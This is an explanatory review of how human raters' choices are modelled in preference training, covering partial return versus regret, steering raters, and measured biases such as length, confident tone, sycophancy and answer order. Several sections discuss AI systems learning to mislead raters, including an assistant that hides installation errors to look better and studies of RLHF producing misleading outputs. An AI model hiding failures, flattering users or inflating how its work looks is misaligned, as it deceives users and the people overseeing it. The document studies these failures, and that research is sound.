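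## What a choice is evidence of: outcomes, decisions or appearances

Even a careful rater's choices can make a preference model inaccurate if the rater uses a different criterion from the one built into the model. Someone comparing two clips of a robot might choose the one with the better outcome, the one in which the robot made better decisions, or the one that merely looked better on screen.

### Total reward or distance from the best

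Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the total reward the robot collects during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return. Write R for the partial return of a clip. The usual model is then Bradley–Terry with R as the score:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( R(1) − R(2) )

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V* be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

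regret = V*(start) − ( R + V*(end) )

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( regret(2) − regret(1) )

Suppose a robot on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a charging station, so the best total from a square n steps away is −n. Two clips start five steps from the station and last two steps each. The robot walks towards the station in one clip and away from it in the other.

| | Towards the station | Away from the station |
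|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip (R) | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that raters will split 50–50, while the regret model predicts that 98% will pick the robot walking towards the station. If both clips started at the same square and ran until the robot reached the station, the two models would make the same prediction, because nothing would be left to happen after either clip.

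The partial-return and regret models also give different predictions when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100, so that buying it loses 0.9 on average. A clip of somebody buying a winning ticket has a partial return of 99, and the partial-return model predicts that nearly all raters will prefer it to a clip of somebody keeping their money. To avoid crediting a decision for good luck, Knox and colleagues define regret in such cases by adding up, over the steps of a clip, how much worse each action is on average than the best action available. The buyer's regret is therefore 0.9 even when the ticket wins, and the regret model predicts that 71% of raters will prefer the clip without the purchase.

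### What each kind of choice could reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine which policies are best. If raters choose by partial return, there are three situations in which even that many comparisons don't determine the best policies.

In the first case, raters make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is better on average, but if the prize were 9, the safe option would be better. A rater who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the choices can't show whether the gamble is better than the safe option. Occasional mistakes would help, as in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, because their frequency shows how large the gaps in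 reward are.

The second situation arises when the robot's actions affect how soon a task ends. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so no comparison between them changes. But in the charging example, it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the best policy is never to reach the station.

The third involves clips with only one step. Comparing them gives no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models uses such comparisons, treating each response as a single step.

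These proofs describe what ideal raters could reveal. Regret's advantage in them depends on raters recognising the best behaviour when they see it, which people may not be able to do.

Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game to find out which model describes people better. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Coins, roadblocks and road surfaces changed the score by smaller amounts. The workers then compared short clips of the van. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

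The average loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the choice the rater actually made. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, which is direct evidence that they did not judge by partial return alone.

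With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, learning under the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than learning under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always produced it. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a van moving at random.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

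If people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by partial return, training produces a number for each step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this number approximates the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the charging example, each step towards the station has an advantage of 0 and each step away has −2.

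Using exact advantages as rewards does little harm. A policy that maximises their total still goes straight to the station, whatever the discount factor, and learning may be faster because each reward immediately shows whether the action was right.

The problem is again that adding a constant to every step doesn't change the comparisons. If training adds 1.5 to every advantage, a step towards the station earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The robot can then gain 1 point per round trip by stepping back and forth, so it never charges. If training adds only 0.5, the robot loses 1 point per round trip, so it goes to the station as it should.

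Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, using artificial choices generated by the regret model. They compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with taking the action with the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best round trip predicted which would do better. Misreading an advantage as a reward is therefore often harmless, but it can make a system avoid finishing its task or finish too early. Adding clips that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for each extra step, moved the constant closer to its proper value, but not all the way.

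The same paper also reinterprets preference training for chatbots. Although a conversation has many turns, developers usually treat each response as a separate task and train the policy to maximise that response's immediate score. If raters' choices reflect partial return, this ignores everything after the response. If they reflect regret, the score already accounts for how the rater expected later turns to go, so maximising it one response at a time makes sense.

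Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form and the system asks where they live. A rater who judges only the help given in that reply will mark it down, while a rater who considers the rest of the conversation may prefer it to a confident answer for the wrong country. The training code is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that it is more consistent, but they report no experiment on how raters choose between chatbot answers.

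### Learning a policy from regret

Calculating regret normally requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which is what training is supposed to find. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a substitution similar to the one behind DPO.

They start from a form of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for acting unpredictably. The weight of this bonus is α, which plays a similar role to β. In this setting the best policy π* satisfies

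advantage of an action = α log π*(action)

so an action's probability reveals how far it falls short. With α at 1, an action that the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one that it takes 5% of the time has an advantage of −3.0. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms gives a loss that contains only the policy:

loss = −log σ( α × sum of log π over the chosen clip − α × sum of log π over the rejected clip )

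Suppose the policy gives the two actions in clip 1 probabilities of 80% and 50%, and those in clip 2 probabilities of 20% and 50%. With α at 1 and no discounting, the predicted chance that a rater picks clip 1 is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the rater picks clip 2, the loss is 1.61, and training makes the actions in clip 2 more likely relative to those in clip 1.

The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so training can't add a constant to all their logarithms. This removes the problem that could keep the robot from charging. With limited data, though, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that keep to actions in the data. DPO is a special case of their method in which each clip is one action and both clips start from the same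 point.

The method beat earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison and the policy received exact measurements of the scene. When the policy worked from images, the method performed about as well as one that learned a reward first, but it trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

In those tests, a program produced the choices by estimating regret, so the results show how well the method works if raters follow the regret model. A smaller test used 100 or 500 choices by real people on each of four walking and hopping tasks. The new method scored 109 on one hopping task, where two reward-based methods scored 89 and 87. On one walking task it scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the choices there didn't follow regret, because a single person had made them using rules planned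 in advance. Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method and repeats the criticism of reward-based models of choice.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

Another option is to keep the preference model and change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with the delivery game. All participants first learned the game's rewards. The researchers then steered some towards partial return and others towards regret, and did not steer a control group.

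They tried three ways of steering people's choices towards partial return or regret. In the first, the screen showed each clip's value for the chosen quantity, which would be impossible in practice because the developer would need to know the true reward. In the second, participants learned to calculate the quantity and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In a variation, participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how often choices matched each rule.

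| Method | Rule | Steered and control participants | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
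| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Choices in all four control groups matched regret more closely than partial return, which supports the earlier finding about how people choose when nobody steers them. This also left less room to steer people towards regret. Teaching regret may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. Participants who had learned regret had more trouble focusing than those who had learned partial return.

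The teaching and question experiments used very small groups. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, although ten people made around 500 of them, so a few unusual participants could have shifted a result.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In another experiment with 10 people per group, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to random places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping that participants would consider how the van's prospects had changed, including through luck. The question instead moved their choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

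### Better measurement or manufactured agreement?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people turn a reward into choices, without changing the reward itself. In the delivery game this claim is reasonable, because the researchers taught everyone the rewards and tested their understanding. The question "Which path do you prefer?" also leaves open whether a lucky outcome should count. A more precise question gets everyone to judge the same thing, as when a survey asks for income before tax instead of just "income". Rewards learned from the choices of people who were taught regret produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices.

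The results for partial return are more worrying. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Participants followed partial return far more often after the training, even though many had reservations about it. Their choices fitted the model better, but the reward learned from those choices was worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to the identifiability problems of partial return.

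A better fit between the model and the choices is therefore weak evidence of better measurement, as is agreement between raters. A convincing test needs something measured separately from the choices. In the delivery game, this is the true reward. For language models, a developer could check whether trained raters pick the code that later runs correctly, or the advice that users still endorse a month later.

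Whether training raters is legitimate also depends on what the developer wants to learn from them. If the developer has decided that accuracy matters more than tone, teaching raters to judge accuracy helps them apply that standard. If the developer wants to learn how much people care about tone, the same training replaces the raters' views with the developer's.

### Raters judge what they can see

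Instructions can't help raters judge something they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did and have to guess the rest. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what might have happened, works out the average value under that belief, and chooses between options by the Bradley–Terry rule. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary preference training then learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

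Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Some made-up values show how this can mislead a rater. A successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4, because the user will discover the problem later. Doing nothing is worth 0 and also produces no message. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the outcome looks worth −0.4.

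This rater, choosing between a failure with a visible error and one with a hidden error, picks the hidden error 93% of the time. A rater who saw everything would pick it 27% of the time. If half of all installations succeed, the assistant's average value is 1.0 when it shows errors and 0.5 when it hides them. The learned score is 1.0 for showing errors and 2.3 for hiding them, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. With these numbers, hiding errors gets the higher learned score unless the rater thinks there is at least a 75% chance that an output with no visible error is hiding a failure.

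Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that maximises the learned score but isn't truly the best must have at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation means making results look better than they are, as with the hidden error. Overjustification means making the actual results worse in order to make a good impression, as when an assistant fills its output with unnecessary detail to show that it did the work.

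The developer could try to correct for this by modelling what raters believe. This sometimes recovers the true values but sometimes leaves them ambiguous. In the example, comparisons involving silent logs reveal only −0.4, the average of their two possible values weighted by the rater's belief. That average fits values of 0 for doing nothing and −4 for a hidden failure, but it fits −0.4 for both equally well. Even a developer who knows the rater's belief exactly can't choose between these pairs of values without more information, such as comparisons from a rater who sees the full log.

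In the Pell Grant example, the preference model lacked information about the raters. Here the raters lack information about the system. Chatbot users are often in this position, since they may rate an answer without seeing the web pages the system read to write it. (Persuasive answers can also mislead raters who have read every word.)

### Shortcuts and neighbouring options

Even when raters can see everything relevant, they may not weigh all of it. Comparing two long answers properly takes time, and a rater paid per comparison has a reason to judge by something quicker to check, such as which answer cites a source or has clearer headings.

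Such shortcuts are hard to model because people may use them for some pairs and not others. Suppose half the pairs are short answers and half are long. Raters check the facts in short answers, and the accurate one wins 90% of the time. They judge long answers by layout, so accuracy makes no difference and the accurate one wins 50% of the time. A simple preference model that gives accuracy the same weight everywhere would predict a 70% win rate for accurate answers of either length. A more flexible model would fit the choices better by learning that accuracy matters only in short answers, but it would be a worse guide to value, because accuracy still matters in long answers even when raters don't check it.

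A cognitively faithful model, one that represents the steps people take to decide, could instead treat the layout rule as a shortcut and estimate the value of accuracy from short answers alone. This requires assuming that raters value accuracy as much in long answers as in short ones. The choices alone can't justify that assumption, because raters who didn't care about accuracy in long answers would choose the same way.

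The other options can also influence a choice. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described what psychologists now call the attraction effect. Adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can make people more likely to choose A. A random-utility model with fixed values cannot produce this effect, because in such a model an extra option can only take choices from the others. In Debreu's example of the recordings, by contrast, the new option mostly took choices from the one it resembled.

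This could affect preference data when raters see several answers at once, as those of Ouyang and colleagues did. Suppose raters would split evenly between answers A and B if shown only those two, but the list also contains a worse version of A. If the worse version makes A look better, so that raters rank A above B 60% of the time, the recorded comparisons of A and B imply a score gap of 0.41, which would be zero without the extra answer. Splitting the ranking into pairs discards the information needed to detect this effect.

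Raters may also choose differently depending on what they think their choices are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Such a choice is evidence of how the rater wants the system to behave, and may not show which of the two answers the rater would rather receive.

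### When the model of the rater is wrong

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats each rater as having an implicit probability distribution over responses, with higher probabilities for responses the rater likes more. Training on the rater's choices recovers this distribution if the developer's assumption about how raters turn these probabilities into choices is right. If the assumption is wrong, which the paper calls annotator misspecification, training can learn something else.

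Suppose a rater's distribution gives response A a probability of 60% and response B 20%. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the rater would pick A over B 75% of the time, and a developer could correctly infer that A is three times as probable as B. But if the rater exaggerates differences and chooses in proportion to the squares of these probabilities, A wins 90% of comparisons and the developer infers that A is nine times as probable. The fitted model still correctly predicts how often the rater picks A over B, so testing it on new choices wouldn't reveal that the inferred ratio is wrong. A policy trained to match the inferred distribution would write B too rarely.

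In simulations with known raters, *A density estimation perspective* shows that training fails when the assumed model of how raters choose is wrong. With several kinds of rater, fixing this would require discovering the groups without labels, which the paper calls "a difficult and open problem". The paper also reports that comparisons steered a language model reasonably well, and argues that a developer can move a model in the right direction without recovering the whole distribution. That is some reassurance when the wrong assumption only exaggerates differences, as with the squared probabilities, but much less for the installation assistant, where it reverses the order of the two policies.

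## Measured biases in human comparisons of model answers

Researchers look for raters' shortcuts in two ways. One way is to check which features the winning answers share in existing choices. This takes little work, but it can't distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for good answers that happen to be long. The other is to rewrite an answer so that one feature changes and everything else stays as close as possible to the original, then see whether people's choices change.

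### Length and formatting

People tend to choose the longer answer when comparing two. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies from 2020 to 2024 that found this. But the average difference in length can be small. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. That doesn't rule out a strong preference for longer answers, because the two answers in most pairs were nearly the same length.

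Recent measurements of length bias vary with the task and the language. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in language-model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers English, Urdu, Norwegian and Hindi, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where the longer answer won 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. Compared with the human raters, GPT-4o-mini favoured length by 11.3 points more and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. In a test on long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them (59%), people had picked the concise answer and GPT-4o the long one.

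Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's quality scores rose with answer length until the answers became repetitive, and then fell. Correcting for length by subtracting a fixed amount per word would therefore be wrong for both short and very long answers.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. A Bradley–Terry fit to the votes estimates each model's strength. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared its answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

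In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the leaderboard for length and markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The standard way to do this is to add style to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

The fit estimates γ together with the strengths. Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time, a gap of 0.49 in log-odds, and the extra length of A's answers typically accounts for 0.3 of that gap. The adjusted gap is 0.19, so A would win about 55% of the time if both models wrote answers of the same length.

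The ranking changed after the adjustment, and Li and colleagues concluded that style strongly affects a model's position. LMArena later noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally, and its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds.

The style adjustment is still an analysis of existing votes. If thorough answers are usually long, γ includes some of the effect of thoroughness, and the adjustment penalises models for giving more information. Arena raises the same problem with sentiment, since positive answers may also be better. The adjusted ranking shows how much the original depends on style, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. It also doesn't adjust for refusals, which are more a matter of substance than style.

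*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena, warns that users may trust a fast response more than a slow one, regardless of content. It describes most such effects as ordinary tendencies in human judgment rather than labelling mistakes, which makes them hard to remove while collecting votes.

### Confident tone

A confident answer isn't more likely to be true, so raters who trust it more are misjudging its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters do this by giving language models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, authoritatively, or with no special tone. Other versions of the instruction varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. The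 researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers ranked the three tones in the reverse order. The reported percentages imply small samples, about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the authoritative answers may not have been less accurate. The samples do support the conclusion that crowd workers missed most errors, and missed far more when the answer sounded confident.

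The effect of assertiveness on overall quality scores is less clear. The two scores correlated at 0.68, but good answers may just seem more assertive to people. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on 900 outputs, crowd workers' quality scores fell sharply when an answer refused a reasonable request but only slightly when it contained a factual error.

One fault in an answer also affects how raters judge its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts without regard to the request.

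This evidence dates from 2023, and the models have changed a great deal since then, but the finding concerns human readers, who have changed less. *Reward Bias Substitution* still lists expressed confidence and sycophancy among the features most likely to grow when a developer suppresses length.

### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described the answers in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by readable features, such as whether an answer is truthful or matches the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

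The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters (about 72%). Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though the researchers used no stronger word than "somewhat" for the overall effect. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so raters didn't choose flattery over truth in general. But an agreeable answer had an advantage over an equally truthful one, which can decide the outcome when the other answer is only slightly more truthful.

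Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were small. Its own analysis of the Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, with many ties, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. A study that counts every agreement as sycophancy will overstate the bias, because agreeing is the best response when a user says something true, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun.

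Personal advice may be different. Another study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. Those users were being flattered themselves, while paid raters often judge flattery addressed to somebody else.

### Order on the screen

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, on roughly 9,000 tasks. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were tied after averaging. The second answer therefore won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner, a shift of 0.13 in log-odds from an even split. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%, while stronger preferences favored it by 23.1% to 21.7%.

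The researchers suggest that people may remember the second answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Annotators also favored the second answer in their separate helpfulness ratings (39.3% to 33.9%), but they gave those ratings while looking at the same two answers, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

People seem to be much less sensitive to answer order than language-model judges. *MTalk-Bench* found almost no position bias in people. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite work from 2023 that put the position bias of language-model judges between 25% and 75%. Newer judges are still biased, but less so. In *PRIMEAPE*, language-model judges asked about overall quality picked whichever answer came first, even when the order was swapped, in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%.

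Until 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. It then began to shuffle them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first. The advantage of being first grew with the number of answers on the page.

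In pairwise comparisons, developers can counter this bias by randomising the order of the answers. If the better answer leads by 0.5 in log-odds and the second position adds 0.13, the better answer wins 65.3% of the time when it comes second and 59.1% when it comes first. The average is 62.2%, almost exactly what raters with no position bias would produce. If one model's answers always came second, the 0.13 would bias the results in that model's favour.

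### How raters' error rates changed after training

Training can also change how easy an answer is to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge whether a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning were correct. The two tasks had known right answers and used 250 questions each. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

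The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task | Reward used in training | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's judgments on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

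An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. They didn't try less hard, either. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators judged one output at a time, and only the middle row involves a reward model fitted to pairwise choices. Later work has overturned that row's result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original training. About 35% of the programming prompts reached the model with part of the text cut off. The three researchers reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. According to ICLR Blogposts, after they fixed the bugs and used a newer base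 model, training greatly improved the model's accuracy, and the model no longer seemed to learn to mislead.

The critics don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The error rates are a valid measure of how badly people judged those particular outputs, but they are poor evidence that ordinary preference training produces such outputs.

### Five features, altered one at a time

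In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered the answers themselves, which studies of existing choices can't do. They added one of five features: length, structure such as a list, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They made 100 pairs for each feature.

To make a pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. People and models compared the two rewrites and never saw the original. If they had compared a rewrite with the original, anything GPT-4o changed by accident, such as smoother grammar, would have appeared in only one of the two answers.

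Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. For vagueness, where the questions were about research on language processing, three of the study's researchers judged the pairs, so the judges knew the hypothesis.

Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. The table shows how often humans and reward models favoured the altered version, and how often a reward model's choice differed from the human majority's.

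| Feature added | People favoured it | Reward models favoured it | Models contradicted the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Between the figures for structure and jargon |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Agreement | About 50% | Slightly less than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Far less than the models | About 61% | Over 50% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree too. An individual judge disagreed with the majority about 22% of the time on average, and this understates the disagreement because each judge's own vote counted towards the majority. On jargon, the models matched people's choices no better than chance. A program that favoured the jargon version in a random 47.5% of pairs would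 differ from people 49% of the time.

Similar average rates can hide differences on individual pairs. People and models favoured the agreeable version about equally often, but they made different choices on 40.6% of the pairs.

People preferred the shorter version about two times in three, even though longer answers tend to win in ordinary data. The older findings on length probably reflect raters' preference for content, since ordinary long answers contain more of it. The comparison doesn't fully separate length from content, because the sample answer that GPT-4o lengthened gained some new details along with the padding.

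Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured the features on average, and +0.36 for reward models, which favoured them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, which is right about the size of the correlations but leaves out their opposite signs.

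Three general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also judged the pairs. They chose the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with these models to save money would have introduced a bias toward flattery that the human raters didn't show in this test.

### Who labelled the training data

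To find the source of the reward models' preferences, the paper examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset all four models were trained on. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The paper attributes these choices to human annotators.

Most of them weren't human. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the first release, which had 81,973 pairs. (The four reward models used a revised version, whose counts may differ a little.)

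| Who decided which answer was better | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

Even the 17% contains few direct choices between answers. About half comes from HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer separately. Liu and colleagues kept pairs in which one answer had a higher helpfulness score. The other half comes from a safety dataset that used a rule to pick the winner, which was the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer if it was harmless.

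So the 65.5% mostly reflects another reward model's preferences, and it can't show that people's choices led these models to favour lists. The study also can't show how much bias a reward model adds when it learns from people alone, because these models learned mainly from machine labels. The evidence that people like lists comes from the altered pairs, where people favoured the structured version almost nine times in ten.

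### Rater bias and model bias

The altered pairs show that a preference model's bias can differ from the raters' bias. Rater bias is a gap between the value of the answers and people's choices, while model bias is a gap between those choices and the model's scores, and either can exist without the other.

A model can pick up a liking for length from raters who have none. Suppose raters care only about how many correct facts an answer contains, and pick the answer with more facts 80% of the time. Suppose also that the longer answer has more facts in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins

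0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of comparisons. A preference model that can't tell correct facts from false ones, but can easily measure length, learns to give the longer answer a 62% chance. Then somebody pads an answer without adding any facts. Raters are indifferent or annoyed, and the model raises the score. This matches the length result in the altered pairs, where people favoured the longer version 33.7% of the time and the models 60.1%.

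If raters instead liked length for its own sake and ignored the facts, the longer answer could also win 62% of the time, but the remedy would be different. When raters choose based on facts, the developer needs a better model, or examples in which length and facts are not correlated. A model that favors length is correctly predicting the raters' choices if they like length for its own sake, so the problem then lies with the raters.

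Altered pairs separate these cases only because people judge them too. Comparing a model with the human majority detects model bias but doesn't show whether the majority was right. On structure, the reward models agreed with people 87% of the time, so they modeled people's preferences well, but that agreement doesn't show whether the answers with lists were better. Detecting rater bias requires an outside standard, such as the fact-checking by Hosking and colleagues or the known answers that Wen and colleagues used.

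### Repair with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. For example, if one plain answer about exercise had beaten another, the new pair kept the winner and replaced the loser with a version full of jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained each model further on them. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

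The table gives the change in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Feature | How often models favour the altered version | How often models contradict people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
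| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The average rate of contradicting people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the drop was clear only for jargon and vagueness. The intervals are wide because each feature had only about 90 usable pairs. They also treat the before and after results as separate samples, although both used the same pairs, so a paired analysis might have given narrower intervals.

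The repair seems to have overcorrected for structure and agreement. The models already favoured lists as much as people did, and favoured agreement slightly less. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they trained the models against it even though the models didn't overvalue it. The method works when a developer already knows that the model favours a feature more than people do, but if the developer only assumes this, the method can make an accurate model inaccurate.

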